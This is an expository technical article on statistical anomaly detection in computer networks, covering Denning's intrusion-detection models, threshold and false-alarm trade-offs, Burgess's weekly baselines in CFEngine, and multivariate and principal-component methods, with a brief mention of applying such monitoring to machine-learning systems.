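# Probabilistic anomaly detection in distributed computer systems and its use for monitoring machine-learning systems

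## What anomaly detection is and what it watches

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that do not fit a model of normal behaviour. In computing, operators usually record what their machines do over some days or weeks and fit a statistical model, called the baseline, to the record. Software then compares each new observation with the baseline and raises an alarm when the difference is large enough. Banks use much the same method to look for money laundering, while operators of computer networks mostly use it to find failed components and intruders.

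An anomaly, in this sense, is an observation that is improbable under the baseline, whether or not it is harmful. *A Survey of Graph-based Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Distributed Systems* (Danesh Pazho, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower definition that counts only non-benign changes, so a memory upgrade or the removal of a user would not qualify, however unusual it looked. Detecting only harmful changes is a sensible aim for a monitoring operation as a whole, but a statistical model cannot meet it alone, because the model only estimates how probable an observation is. Someone has to investigate separately whether the event caused harm.

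### Many machines and their records

A distributed system is a set of computers that work together by exchanging messages over a network, such as a company's office network or the servers behind a web shop. One machine can stop while the rest carry on, so there is often no yes-or-no answer to whether the system is working. Failures can also spread. Many cloud applications now consist of microservices, small programs that each do one task and call on one another, and *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026) describes how a failure in one can quickly degrade the others. The machines also produce far too many records for anyone to read by hand.

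One kind of record is the metric, a number measured repeatedly over time, such as connections per minute. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, recommends four metrics for any service that people use: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how much demand there is), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how full the scarcest resource is). The choice of metric matters because an average can hide slow requests. In the chapter's example, a service answers in 100 milliseconds on average, even though 1% of its requests take five seconds and account for half of that average.

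A log is a file to which a program adds a line for each event, such as a login. A trace records the path of a single request from service to service. Anomalies look different in metrics, logs and traces. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) gives as examples a spike in processor use for metrics, an unusual parameter in an otherwise normal line for logs, and a delayed response from one service for traces.

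Anomaly detectors can also watch network flow records, which show which devices contacted each other. Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States released about 90 days of these records from its own network, together with logs of logins and program starts on its Windows computers. Each flow record gives the start time and duration, the two devices, the protocol, the port number at each end, and the number of packets and bytes each side sent (Turcotte, Kent and Hash, 2017, *Unified Host and Network Data Set*). The records leave out the contents of the communication, which is a loss, but it means they can still be used when the traffic is encrypted.

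The daily number of connections in the laboratory's data rises and falls with the five-day working week, so a baseline must account for traffic that is ordinary on a Tuesday but would be strange on a Sunday. The data are also messy, and a baseline fitted to them describes the recording equipment as well as the machines. Routers export a separate record for each direction of a conversation and do not note which side began it, so Turcotte and colleagues had to infer the direction, largely from the port numbers. Network addresses pass from one machine to another, so the team replaced them with machine names where it could. Even then, about 70% of the combined records showed traffic in one direction only, largely because the laboratory had set its equipment to export just one direction on many routes.

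### Misuse as abnormal use

In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), the computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave the classic statement of the idea that ordinary usage statistics could expose an intruder. She hypothesized that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns of use can reveal security violations.

In one of her examples, someone trying to guess a password produces an unusually high rate of failed logins, either for one account or across the whole system. In another, an intruder logs in with a stolen password. The login is valid, so no rule about passwords will catch it, but its time, place or connection type may not match the account owner's habits. The intruder may also spend the session browsing directories, whereas the owner would have been editing and compiling programs.

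To test for such things a monitor needs records in a regular form. Denning's audit record has six fields:

- the subject, who or what acts (usually a user)
- the action, such as logging in, reading or executing
- the object acted on, such as a file or a program
- the exception condition, which holds any error that the system returned
- the resource usage, such as processor time or the number of records read
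- the time stamp

Denning gives the example of a user, Smith, who tries to copy a game into a system library without permission to write there. The command produces three records, which show Smith executing the copy program, reading the game file, and attempting to write to the library. The third record has a write violation in its exception field. Because each record concerns a single object, a monitor can keep separate counts of Smith's normal use of each object. Denning proposed five statistical models for judging whether a new count fits the old ones.

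A flow record has much the same structure, with one device as the subject, another as the object, and bytes as the resource usage. It has no exception field, so a refused login and a successful one may differ only in how many bytes the devices exchanged.

The hypothesis can fail in two ways. Legitimate users sometimes behave unusually for good reasons, and a patient intruder who keeps to the account owner's habits leaves little abnormal behaviour to detect.

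### Signatures and anomalies

Signature detection, the older and simpler method, raises an alarm when activity matches a description of known bad behaviour. Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), written for the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named "freepics.exe", which are the marks of a known piece of malware. A signature that looks for that file name catches the email every time, but it fails if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". An anomaly detector might instead flag the infected computer for sending far more email than it ever did before, even if nobody has yet described the malware.

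The guide is old, and NIST has never replaced it. The agency drafted a revision in 2012 but later retired the draft. Later experience has, if anything, strengthened the guide's argument on this point. Some intruders now bring hardly any malware and instead use the administrative tools already installed on the machines they enter, which security staff call "living off the land". *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partner agencies in five countries, notes that such intrusions leave few of the usual known-bad indicators. Even when there is a telltale command, an attacker can often abbreviate its words and get the same result. The guidance therefore tells organisations to maintain baselines of network, user and application activity, and to use software that continually compares current activity with them.

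That advice is based partly on exercises in which CISA staff attacked networks with their owners' permission. Defenders rarely noticed the attacks, and in many cases the organisation had no baseline an analyst could use to recognise abnormal activity. The exercises are good evidence that defenders without baselines miss such attacks, but weaker evidence that baselines would have caught them. The agencies concede that even well-run organisations struggle to tell an intruder from an administrator when both use the same tools.

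Anomaly detection also has drawbacks. Scarfone and Mell describe a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If operators fit the baseline to two weeks without that job, it will set off an alarm the first time it runs. If an intruder was already active in those weeks, the intruder's activity becomes part of the baseline. Analysts know which threat a signature alarm matched, but with an anomaly alarm they may have to work out what was unusual and why. Most products combine the two methods, which seems right, since catching threats that have already been described takes less effort with signatures.

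### Faults and intruders

Engineers who look for faults and analysts who look for intruders often work from the same records, but they give nearly opposite advice about alarms. Google's chapter tells engineers never to alert a person just because "something seems a bit weird", and it advises against systems that try to learn their own thresholds. It recommends reserving alarms for problems that are hurting users or are about to, because people who are paged too often start to skim or ignore alerts, including the real ones. The team behind Bigtable, one of Google's databases, once had so many alerts that it spent its time sorting through them and often missed the problems that affected users.

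The chapter makes an exception for security auditing, provided that it covers a very narrow part of the system. A fault usually causes visible symptoms, such as slow or failed requests, and an engineer can set an alarm on those. An intruder wants the service to keep running normally, and may change methods on learning what sets off the alarm, so unusual behavior may be the only sign the defender has. Some researchers who study faults are less cautious than Google about anomaly detection. Pham surveys a line of research that applies it to faults, on the grounds that operators need to find a failure before it spreads.

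### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A detector first gives each observation an anomaly score, a number that measures how far the observation departs from the baseline. Suppose a server averages 40 failed logins an hour, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of 10. An hour with 75 failures is 3.5 standard deviations above the average, so its score is 3.5. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One common rule, which Pham finds in several fault detectors, sets this threshold at 3. The alarm condition is then x > μ + 3σ, where x is the new measurement, μ the average and σ the standard deviation. On this server, that means more than 70 failures in an hour.

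Suppose that somebody was guessing passwords in 100 of 10,000 such hours. The base rate, the share of all observations that are harmful, is then 1%. Suppose also that the scores of the harmless hours follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of the attack hours follow a curve of the same shape centred on 3.5. These figures are invented, but the counts are calculated from them.

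| Outcome | Threshold at 2 | Threshold at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, alarm (detection) | 93 | 69 |
| Attack, no alarm (miss) | 7 | 31 |
| Harmless, alarm (false alarm) | 225 | 13 |
| Harmless, no alarm | 9,675 | 9,887 |

Three rates summarise a column. The detection rate is the share of harmful observations that raise an alarm, which is 93 out of 100 with the threshold at 2. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless observations that raise an alarm, which is 225 out of 9,900, or 2.3%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, which is 93 out of 318, or 29%. The last two are easy to confuse, but a detector that flags only 2.3% of harmless observations can still be wrong in seven out of ten alarms, as it is here. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the detector, and it falls further when harmful observations are rarer.

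Raising the threshold to 3 removes 212 false alarms and raises precision to 84%, but the detector misses 24 more attacks and its detection rate falls to 69%. Scarfone and Mell, who call false alarms "false positives" and misses "false negatives", observe that reducing one usually increases the other, and that many organisations accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. Google's engineers tend to prefer fewer false alarms, even if they miss more, because they worry about tiring their colleagues.

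Moving the threshold only trades missed attacks against false alarms. Reducing both at once requires scores that separate attacks from ordinary use more cleanly. If the scores for attack hours centred on 5 instead of 3.5, a threshold of 3 would catch 98 of the 100 attack hours with the same 13 false alarms. That improvement comes from better records or a better baseline.

The table makes real detectors look more accurate and easier to evaluate than they are. Counts of failed logins have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so a real threshold of 3 would probably produce more than 13 false alarms. Filling in the table also requires knowing which hours were attacks. Danesh Pazho and colleagues call the number of labelled data sets for anomaly detection "alarmingly low", partly because labelling takes experts and their time. An operator without labels can count the alarms and investigate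 each one, but most of the misses stay uncounted.

### Learned systems

A growing share of the software on these networks consists of learned systems, such as email classifiers and language models that answer questions, whose behaviour comes from training on data. They run on ordinary servers and produce ordinary metrics and logs, which can look healthy even when the answers are bad. Google's chapter notes the same problem in conventional software, where a server can return a success response with the wrong content, an error that a count of failed requests will miss. This kind of error is a central worry with learned systems because a wrong answer may arrive as quickly and be as well formed as a right one.

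Operators can record the inputs and outputs of such a system. If they run the model themselves, they can also record its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an input. If the system is an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line, they can record its actions. These form a sequence of events, each with a subject, an object and a time stamp, much like the events in Denning's audit records.

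## Building a model of normal behaviour for one machine

The simplest baseline covers one metric on one machine, such as the number of people logged in to a server. Denning's five statistical models are different rules for deciding whether the next reading is abnormal, and they are still a good starting point for one machine. She was writing about intruders on a single computer, and Gates and Taylor, in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, complain that later researchers applied her assumptions to whole networks almost unchanged.

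### Denning's five models

Denning's operational model compares each reading with a fixed limit. In her example, more than ten password failures in a short period suggests an attempted break-in. The model does not use past readings, although whoever chose the limit presumably considered some. It works for metrics where people already know roughly what an attack looks like, but it works badly where machines differ. Ten failures in a few minutes might be normal on a university's login server but serious on a payroll machine.

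The mean and standard deviation model extends the three-standard-deviation rule for failed logins by setting limits on both sides of the mean, at a distance of d standard deviations, where d can be any number. The software can compute both statistics from the number of readings, their sum and the sum of their squares, so it only has to store those three numbers. Because the limits come from the data, nobody needs to know beforehand what is normal, and a user whose habits vary a lot gets wider limits than one whose habits are steady. Denning adds that the calculation must include zeros for periods when nothing happened, because leaving them out would bias it.

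This model assumes that normal readings gather around a single typical value. Suppose a backup job transfers 100 gigabytes on half of all nights and nothing on the others. The mean and standard deviation are then both 50 gigabytes. A transfer of 50 gigabytes gets the lowest possible score, although it has never happened and may mean that the backup stopped halfway.

The multivariate model combines two or more related metrics. It can detect an unusual combination of readings even when each reading is normal on its own. For example, it can flag a program that uses a fair amount of processor time but reads and writes almost nothing. It assumes that the relation between the metrics is stable.

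The Markov model deals with the order of events. The software counts how often each type of event follows each other type and turns the counts into a table of probabilities. If a programmer nearly always runs or edits a program after compiling it, then a change to the system's password file right after a compile has a very low probability, and the monitor raises an alarm even if the total number of commands that day is ordinary. The model assumes that the next event depends only on the current one, which is a strong simplification of how people work.

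Later work suggests that event order can be useful even with a simple model. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter studied the sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) that several programs make. They compared four ways of describing normal sequences, from a list of those already seen to a hidden Markov model, which explains the calls by unobserved internal states. They concluded that methods weaker than the hidden Markov model were probably sufficient for this problem.

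Denning's last model, the time series model, uses the order and timing of readings as well as their size. A reading is abnormal if it is improbable at that particular time. The model can detect a busy hour in the middle of the night and, in principle, a slow shift in someone's habits, but Denning noted that it requires more computation than the mean and standard deviation.

### What four standard deviations guarantee

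Anyone who uses the mean and standard deviation has to choose d, and would like to know how often a harmless reading will fall outside the limits. Denning's answer was Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution that has a standard deviation:

P(|x − μ| ≥ dσ) ≤ 1/d²

The variance, σ², is the average squared distance from the mean. If a share p of the readings lies at least dσ from the mean, those readings contribute at least p × d²σ² to that average. This contribution cannot exceed σ², so p is at most 1/d². With d = 4, at most one reading in 16, or 0.0625, can lie outside the limits.

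On a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, the share is about 0.00006, roughly a thousand times smaller. For a metric that the software reads every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week, the Gaussian figure implies an average of one false alarm about every eight weeks. Chebyshev's inequality only caps the average at 126 a week.

Some distributions reach the bound. One example is a server that runs 100 processes at 15 readings out of 16 and either 60 or 140, equally often, at the rest. The mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, so one reading in 16 is exactly four standard deviations from the mean even though nothing is wrong with the server. Most real metrics probably fall between this case and the bell curve. The monitoring guide for CFEngine, a program that configures and repairs computers, warns that fluctuations in real systems are almost never Gaussian and advises readers to treat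 the mean and standard deviation as heuristics.

### A separate baseline for each part of the week

A single mean also works badly when the normal level changes with the time of day. Suppose a web server has about 20 connections at night and 80 in the daytime, with an overall mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 30. A reading of 80 connections at three in the morning is only one standard deviation above that mean. With a baseline for that hour alone, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, the same reading would be 12 standard deviations above the mean.

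*Two Dimensional Time-Series for Anomaly Detection and Regulation in Adaptive Systems* (Burgess, 2002) describes a way to build such a baseline with little computation. Looking back on his earlier years of measuring computer activity, Burgess wrote in *Model-based monitoring with CFEngine* (2012) that computers behave predictably only when they are busy, that they are busy when people use them, and that people keep to a working week. Activity on a busy web server peaked once a day, with the largest peaks usually early in the week. When he overlaid several months of data week by week, the spread at any given time of the week was small compared with the variation over the week.

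Burgess therefore writes time as

t = nP + τ

where P is the length of the period (one week), n counts the weeks, and τ is the time since the current week began. One can picture a paper record wound around a drum one week in circumference, so that each Monday afternoon lies on top of the last. Burgess calls this two-dimensional time, because a reading has neighbours in two directions: the readings just before it in the same week, and the readings at the same time in other weeks.

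Burgess divides the week into 2,016 five-minute slots (12 × 24 × 7). His earlier measurements had shown that significant changes in user activity last about five minutes or longer, so finer slots would add little. Each slot has a label, such as Monday, hour 15, minutes 0 to 5, and its own mean and standard deviation for every metric. His first metrics included the number of users, the number of running processes, the free disk space, and the connections to and from common services such as web and mail.

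Other monitors use the same idea with different time slots. PRTG, a commercial monitor from Paessler, can compare traffic with the average for the same hour of the same weekday. The Tor Project's *User anomalies* describes a method for detecting censorship of the Tor anonymity network from the number of users in each country. The method uses a seven-day interval to allow for weekly patterns.

A weekly baseline mispredicts any pattern that doesn't repeat every week. On a public holiday, for example, an office server looks as if it has failed. One Paessler customer, whose traffic had yearly cycles as well as daily and weekly ones, asked how far back the averages reached. A baseline needs at least a year of history to account for Christmas, and Burgess's method retains much less than that.

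### Updating a slot and forgetting old weeks

When a new reading arrives, the software finds the slot for that time of the week and mixes the reading into the stored mean:

new mean = r × old mean + (1 − r) × reading

The number r, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to past readings, and the new reading has weight 1 − r. Suppose the slot for Monday at 15:00 has a mean of 40, the new reading is 70, and r is 0.7. The new mean is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 70 = 49. The software can then discard the reading.

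The same formula updates the variance, with the squared distance from the mean in place of the reading. Debian's *env_monitor.c*, a recent copy of CFEngine's monitoring code, measures that distance from the old mean. Here the distance is 30, so the new variance is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 900 = 340, and the standard deviation rises from 10 to 18.4. If the next Monday also brings a reading of 70, it will look almost normal, because it will be 21 above the new mean, or only 1.1 standard deviations.

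The code has two safeguards against this. First, if the stored variance is more than twice the latest squared distance, the software replaces the variance with that squared distance. In the example, an ordinary reading of 40 on the second Monday is 9 away from the mean of 49, so the standard deviation drops from 18.4 to 9. The second safeguard applies at random to readings that are very far from normal. The software updates the slot with the actual reading 70% of the time, and otherwise with a value two standard deviations from the mean.

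Each weekly update multiplies the weight of the older data by r, so after N weeks the data in the mean at the start has a combined weight of r^N.

| Weeks | Weight left, r = 0.6 | Weight left, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | 13% | 24% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 13 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

With r = 0.7, the weight of old data falls to 1% in about 13 weeks. For r = 0.6, Burgess's 2002 paper gives 5.5 weeks, but its own formula, r^N = 0.01, gives about 9. The error matters a little, because Burgess relied on the smaller number when he rejected 0.6 for forgetting "a little too quickly". It doesn't affect his other reason for choosing 0.7, which was experience with full records.

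The setting is also easy to misread today. CFEngine's *cf-monitord* manual page calls it "forgetrate", describes it as the weight of new values over old, and gives a default of 0.6. The standard policy file, *controls/cf_monitord.cf*, sets it to 0.7. In the code, the manual's description is true only for the first two weeks, when a new reading gets a weight of 0.7 so that the baseline forms quickly. After that, 0.7 becomes the weight of past values, so an operator who raises the setting to make the baseline adapt faster will slow it down.

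Forgetting old readings quickly makes the estimates noisier. With r = 0.7, a slot's mean is about as reliable as a plain average of (1 + r)/(1 − r), or 5.7, independent readings. That is very little data for estimating a mean, and a standard deviation needs more. Burgess found the five-minute curves too jittery to use as thresholds and smoothed them by also averaging over neighbouring slots. An older CFEngine manual, *Anomaly detection with cfenvd and cfenvgraph*, advises against relying on the monitor for its first six to eight weeks.

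Slow forgetting causes trouble when the machine changes. A software update can alter normal behaviour overnight. Locasto, Cretu and colleagues note in *Post–Patch Retraining for Host–Based Anomaly Detection* that a detector may then classify the new behaviour as malicious unless someone updates its model too. If an update permanently raised the Monday reading from 40 to 70, the slot's mean would climb to 49, 55, 60 and 63 over the first four weeks. An operator who knows about the update would do better to restart the baseline.

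By contrast, steady growth will not raise an alarm in this comparison, however long it continues, and a patient attacker can exploit that. If a metric rises by the same amount every week, the mean trails it by a constant distance. That distance also enters the standard deviation every week, so in the long run the gap between the reading and the mean stays below one standard deviation.

### Two comparisons in one distance

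The same-time-last-week comparison has a companion. Burgess also keeps a running mean and standard deviation of recent readings, whatever their slot, and combines the two comparisons into one anomaly score:

Δ = √( (δ_T/σ_T)² + (δ_P/σ_P)² )

Here δ_T is the distance of the reading from the mean for this time of the week, and σ_T is the standard deviation for the same time. The terms δ_P and σ_P are the same quantities for the recent readings.

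The Monday reading of 70 is 3 standard deviations above its slot's old mean. If traffic has been high for the past hour, with a recent mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, the second part is 0.5 and the distance is √(9 + 0.25) ≈ 3.04. If the recent mean was 30, with the same standard deviation, the second part is 4 and the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. So a sudden jump to 70 scores higher than a level that has already lasted a while, even though the two are equally unusual for a Monday.

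Burgess sets thresholds for the distance at √2, 2√2 and 3√2. The factor √2 appears because a reading one standard deviation from the expected value on both comparisons has a distance of √(1 + 1). We can calculate how often harmless readings would exceed each threshold under different assumptions.

| Distance | Share beyond it, if both parts are Gaussian and independent | Share beyond it, any distribution |
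|---|---|---|
| √2 (1.41) | 37% | no useful limit |
| 2√2 (2.83) | 1.8% | at most 25% |
| 3√2 (4.24) | 0.01% | at most 11% |

The right-hand column comes from the argument behind Chebyshev's inequality. The two squared parts each average 1, so Δ² averages 2, and at most 1/k² of readings can have a distance of k√2 or more. Even if the readings were Gaussian, a single metric would pass the middle grade about 37 times a week when nothing was wrong. CFEngine watches about 80 metrics on each machine, so operators can hardly treat that grade alone as an alarm.

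These calculations assume that the software scores a reading before adding it to the baseline, but the code in Debian's copy adds the reading first. By the time it grades the Monday reading of 70, the slot's mean is already 49 and its standard deviation 18.4, so the weekly part of the score is 1.1 instead of 3. When a reading enters the slot at full value with r = 0.7, the weekly part can never exceed 0.7/√0.3, or 1.28, however extreme the reading, and this is below even the lowest grade. High grades must therefore come mainly from the comparison with recent readings, or from cases where the software reduces an extreme reading before storing it. A similar monitor should score each reading before updating the baseline.

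### What the method costs and what it has caught

Burgess wanted a monitor that could run on every machine all the time, so a large part of his argument concerned storage and computation. He compared two databases made from the same two months of process counts. The full record took 21.1 million bytes and the weekly slots took 1.5 million, a 13.8-fold reduction. Unlike the full record, the slots never grow, and Burgess estimates that they reduce computation about a thousandfold.

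A monitor that uses a lot of computing power can also distort its own data. Burgess describes two student interns, at different companies, who installed a popular monitoring tool on web servers and found sharp peaks in system load at regular intervals. The peaks did not match the web logs. The tool itself was causing them by launching hundreds of commands each time it took readings.

Burgess built his method into CFEngine, which still includes it. Each grade switches on a label, such as "www_in_high_dev2" for incoming web connections two grades above normal. The operator can attach a response to each label. For example, Burgess suggested that a machine might temporarily shut down its mail service if incoming mail rose far above normal for the time of week.

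The evidence that the method finds real trouble is anecdotal. Burgess and his colleagues repeatedly saw a burst of web requests as someone collected email addresses from a site, then a burst of mail as the spam arrived. They also caught students sending spam, from a combination of outgoing mail and extra user processes. But the 2002 paper gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. It compares the compressed baseline with the full record in a pair of graphs that look broadly alike. This shows that the baseline keeps the main features of the data, but it is little evidence of how well the baseline separates attacks from ordinary use.

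CFEngine's developers soon found that large deviations were too common to be interesting by themselves, and added a second measurement for network traffic. They compute the entropy of the source addresses, which measures how widely the connections are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of connections from address i. The older manual prints an alarm from a February evening in 2004, when a machine had 53 incoming web connections against an average of 9.9 and a standard deviation of 16.1. That is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Of the 53 connections, 47 came from one address. The entropy is 0.50, and dividing by ln 53, the value if every connection had come from a different address, gives the 12.7% that the software reported.

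Low entropy like this means that one or a few sources are responsible. CFEngine (2008) explains that the source might be an attacker or a search engine reading the site, while a burst from many addresses might be a coincidence or a distributed attack. Entropy therefore helps an analyst decide where to look first, but it does not identify the cause.

### Machines with too little activity

Burgess reported that the method works badly on machines that people use only occasionally. On a desktop computer, one standard deviation is often smaller than a single event, so one new login can push the reading two standard deviations from normal. Ten years later, he said that the weekly pattern on desktops is just noise and every new event is an anomaly.

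Suppose a workstation gets 20 logins a week, spread evenly, so that each five-minute slot has a 1% chance of containing one. The true mean per slot is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1. A single login is then almost 10 standard deviations above the mean, and this happens 20 times a week. Chebyshev's inequality allows at most 1.01% of readings to be that far out, and the actual share is 1%. A quiet machine is therefore close to the worst case, and the Gaussian figures are useless for it.

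Metrics that move in large steps cause a related problem. Logging in to a graphical desktop may start 20 processes at once, so the process count can jump by many standard deviations when nothing is wrong. Burgess suggested rounding thresholds up to the next whole number and ignoring thresholds close to one. He thought it would help to measure how fast a metric changes as well as its value.

The current code is cruder. It adds 1 to each variance before dividing, so the workstation's single login scores about 1 on the weekly comparison instead of 10. If a reading differs from its mean by less than 6, the software can label it at most a "microanomaly", a category CFEngine describes as generally noise.

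This removes most of the false alarms, but the number 6 applies to every metric, whatever its unit. Six packets are insignificant on a network connection, but five extra users logged in to a payroll machine at night might be very serious. A rule about size also cannot catch the single login with a stolen password that Denning worried about. For a machine that is nearly always idle, a fixed rule such as "nobody logs in here at night", as in Denning's operational model, will probably work better than any learned average.

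Another remedy is to use a distribution meant for small counts. The Poisson distribution describes events that arrive independently at a steady average rate, and its variance equals its mean. *Holt-Winters Forecasting Applied to Poisson*, a draft from 2007, combines it with a seasonal forecasting method. It gives the example of a shop that expects 20 orders between noon and one o'clock on a Friday. Under a Poisson model, the chance of ten orders or fewer is about 1%, so a count of ten is a reasonable sign that something is wrong with the shop's website.

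For the workstation, the Poisson model gives a 1% chance of at least one login in a slot. An operator can see from this that such slots will occur about 20 times a week, whereas "10 standard deviations" suggests something that should never happen. But the model cannot make a single login more informative. For that, the operator would have to use longer slots or record more about each login, such as where it came from.

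### Poisson and long-tailed arrivals

Burgess returned to the problem of distributions four years after his first paper, in *Probabilistic anomaly detection in distributed computer networks* (2006). He keeps the two-dimensional time and the geometric forgetting, and applies them to streams of events whose arrivals are either Poisson or long-tailed. In a long-tailed stream, very large bursts or very long gaps are much more common than a bell curve would predict. The paper also uses lazy evaluation, which means putting off a calculation until its result is needed, and spreads the work over the machines. Burgess argued that anomaly detection on individual hosts had not yet proved practical because training and detection took too much computation.

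The paper also adds a three-tiered probabilistic method for classifying anomalies, intended to pick out probable faults from the symptoms. CFEngine's guide lists three levels for the software's own alarms: at least one standard deviation from the average, at least two, and more than three. It cites this paper for the exact definitions of the averages and deviations.

A long tail can make a threshold that looks strict produce many false alarms. Suppose the readings follow a Pareto distribution, a standard long-tailed curve, in which the chance of exceeding x is x^(−2.5) for x above 1. The mean is 1.67 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so a threshold four standard deviations above the mean is 7.6. About 0.6% of readings exceed it. At one reading every five minutes, a healthy machine would raise 12 or 13 false alarms a week. If the readings followed a bell curve, it would raise one about every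 16 weeks. If the exponent is 2 or less, the Pareto distribution has no finite standard deviation. The software will still compute one from the stored readings, but each very large burst will push it up, and Chebyshev's inequality no longer gives a guarantee.

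## Modelling many machines and their logs together

When two web servers share the requests to one site, their connection counts usually rise and fall together. Suppose one count is slightly high while the other is slightly low. Each count is within its server's normal range, but the combination may mean that the server with the low count has stopped taking its share of the requests. A monitor needs a single model that covers both machines to detect this.

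### A distance that allows for correlation

Denning's multivariate model has a standard form, the multivariate distance d:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings and μ is the list of their means. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each metric varies and how closely each pair varies together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. With only one metric, d is the number of standard deviations between the reading and its mean.

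The formula is easier to follow with two standardised metrics, where a reading of 1 means one standard deviation above the mean. If the readings are a and b and their correlation is ρ, it becomes

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the two servers have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above their means, d² is (1 − 1.8 + 1)/0.19, or 1.05, and the distance is about 1.0. If one is a standard deviation above its mean and the other a standard deviation below, d² is (1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19, or 20, and the distance is about 4.5.

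SRI International, a research institute in California, used this distance in its early intrusion detectors. *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes a prototype that monitored 36 measures of users, remote computers and the system as a whole, and accounted for the correlations between them. When the prototype found an anomaly, it also checked which measures had contributed most.

SRI's next detector, NIDES, left out the correlations. Its score is the average of the squared scores of the individual measures (Javitz and Valdes, 1994, *The NIDES Statistical Component*). This average is 1 for both of the web-server readings above, so the score does not distinguish them. Javitz and Valdes believed the correlations held useful information and suggested that later versions include a second statistic for them.

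NIDES also set its thresholds from past values of the score itself, rather than from textbook formulas for how often a score should be high. Such formulas often assume a bell curve or independent records, but a user who opens a file will probably read it next, so the records are not independent. It makes sense to set thresholds for the multivariate distance in the same way.

The covariance matrix also becomes harder to use as the network grows. Thirty-six metrics have 630 pairs, but 1,000 machines with one metric each have 499,500. The matrix has no inverse unless there are more past readings than metrics. Near-duplicate metrics can make a small discrepancy look anomalous. If the correlation between two metrics is 0.999, a reading of (0.1, −0.1) has a distance of 4.5, although the discrepancy may be only a rounding error.

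### Comparing similar machines

Machines that do the same job can be monitored more simply, by comparing each one with the others. Suppose 20 web servers share a site's traffic. The load they have in common varies with a standard deviation of 30 connections, and each server's own variation around that load has a standard deviation of 5. One server then develops a fault and receives 20 fewer connections than it should.

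The faulty server is only about 0.7 standard deviations below its own historical average, because the shared load varies so much. If the software subtracts the average of the other 19 servers, the shared load cancels out. The difference normally has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the faulty server is 3.9 standard deviations below normal. A public holiday, which would cause a false alarm with a weekly baseline, causes none here because traffic falls on all 20 servers.

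Comparing each server with the group's median works as long as the servers are rarely faulty at the same time, because the median stays within the range of the healthy readings while fewer than half of the servers are faulty. If each server in a group of 20 has a 1% chance of being faulty at a given moment, independently of the rest, the chance that ten or more are faulty at once is about 2 in 10¹⁵.

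A server's difference from the group median doesn't reveal problems that affect every server equally. If a bad software update makes every server lose 20 connections, the median also drops by 20 and each server looks normal. The comparison also misses an intruder who makes the same change on every server. Copies of one trained model are an extreme case because they share the same flaws. Operators should therefore also compare each machine with its own past behaviour.

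Lunt and colleagues at SRI applied the idea to people, with a prototype that could compare users with a group of similar users as well as with their own past. They expected this to help detect employees who abuse legitimate privileges. If an employee has always misused an account, the misuse is part of their baseline, but they may still stand out among colleagues with the same job. The team thought the comparison would be most useful with thousands of users in distinct roles.

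Machines that are modelled together should be similar. A payroll server in a group of web servers, for example, would look abnormal every day. Danesh Pazho and colleagues note that operators can divide a mixed system into groups of similar parts when a method requires it.

The method needs little communication. Each machine sends one number per metric in each interval, and a central computer works out the median and the spread. It can then send those two figures back so that each machine can calculate its own score.

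### Splitting traffic into normal and residual parts

The links of a large network carry different amounts of traffic between different places, so comparing them directly is not much use. Their traffic still follows a common pattern, because people in many places work and sleep at similar times. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) used this pattern to find surges that were hard to see on any single link.

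They studied two backbones, the long-distance networks that connect smaller ones. One was the European network of the US carrier Sprint, with 49 links, and the other was Abilene, which connected American universities and had 41. An origin-destination flow is all the traffic that enters a backbone at one site and leaves at another. A surge in one flow adds traffic to every link on its route, but the other flows on those links can hide it. Recording every flow takes a lot of resources, but operators already count the bytes on each link.

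The method uses principal component analysis, which finds combinations of metrics called components. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. For the two web servers with a correlation of 0.9, the first component is "both up or both down", with a variance of 1.9, and the second is "one up, one down", with a variance of 0.1.

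The multivariate distance uses all the components. To get d², we divide the reading's squared position along each component by that component's variance and add up the results. The reading (1, −1) has a squared position of 0 along the first component and 2 along the second, so d² is 2/0.1, or 20, as before.

Lakhina and colleagues instead set aside the components with the most variance as normal traffic and tested what remained. They arranged a week of data in a table with one row for every ten minutes and one column for each link, and subtracted each link's mean. Three or four components accounted for the vast majority of the variance. They then checked the components in order until one was three standard deviations from its mean at some point in the week. That component and all later ones formed the residual subspace, and the earlier ones (four in each data set) formed the normal subspace.

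If P is the matrix whose columns are the normal components, the software splits each new set of link readings y into two parts:

ŷ = PPᵀy  and  ỹ = y − ŷ

The normal pattern accounts for the part of the traffic ŷ, and ỹ is the residual. The anomaly score is its squared length, ‖ỹ‖². The team computed the threshold from the variances of the residual components and a chosen false alarm rate, using a formula that assumes Gaussian data.

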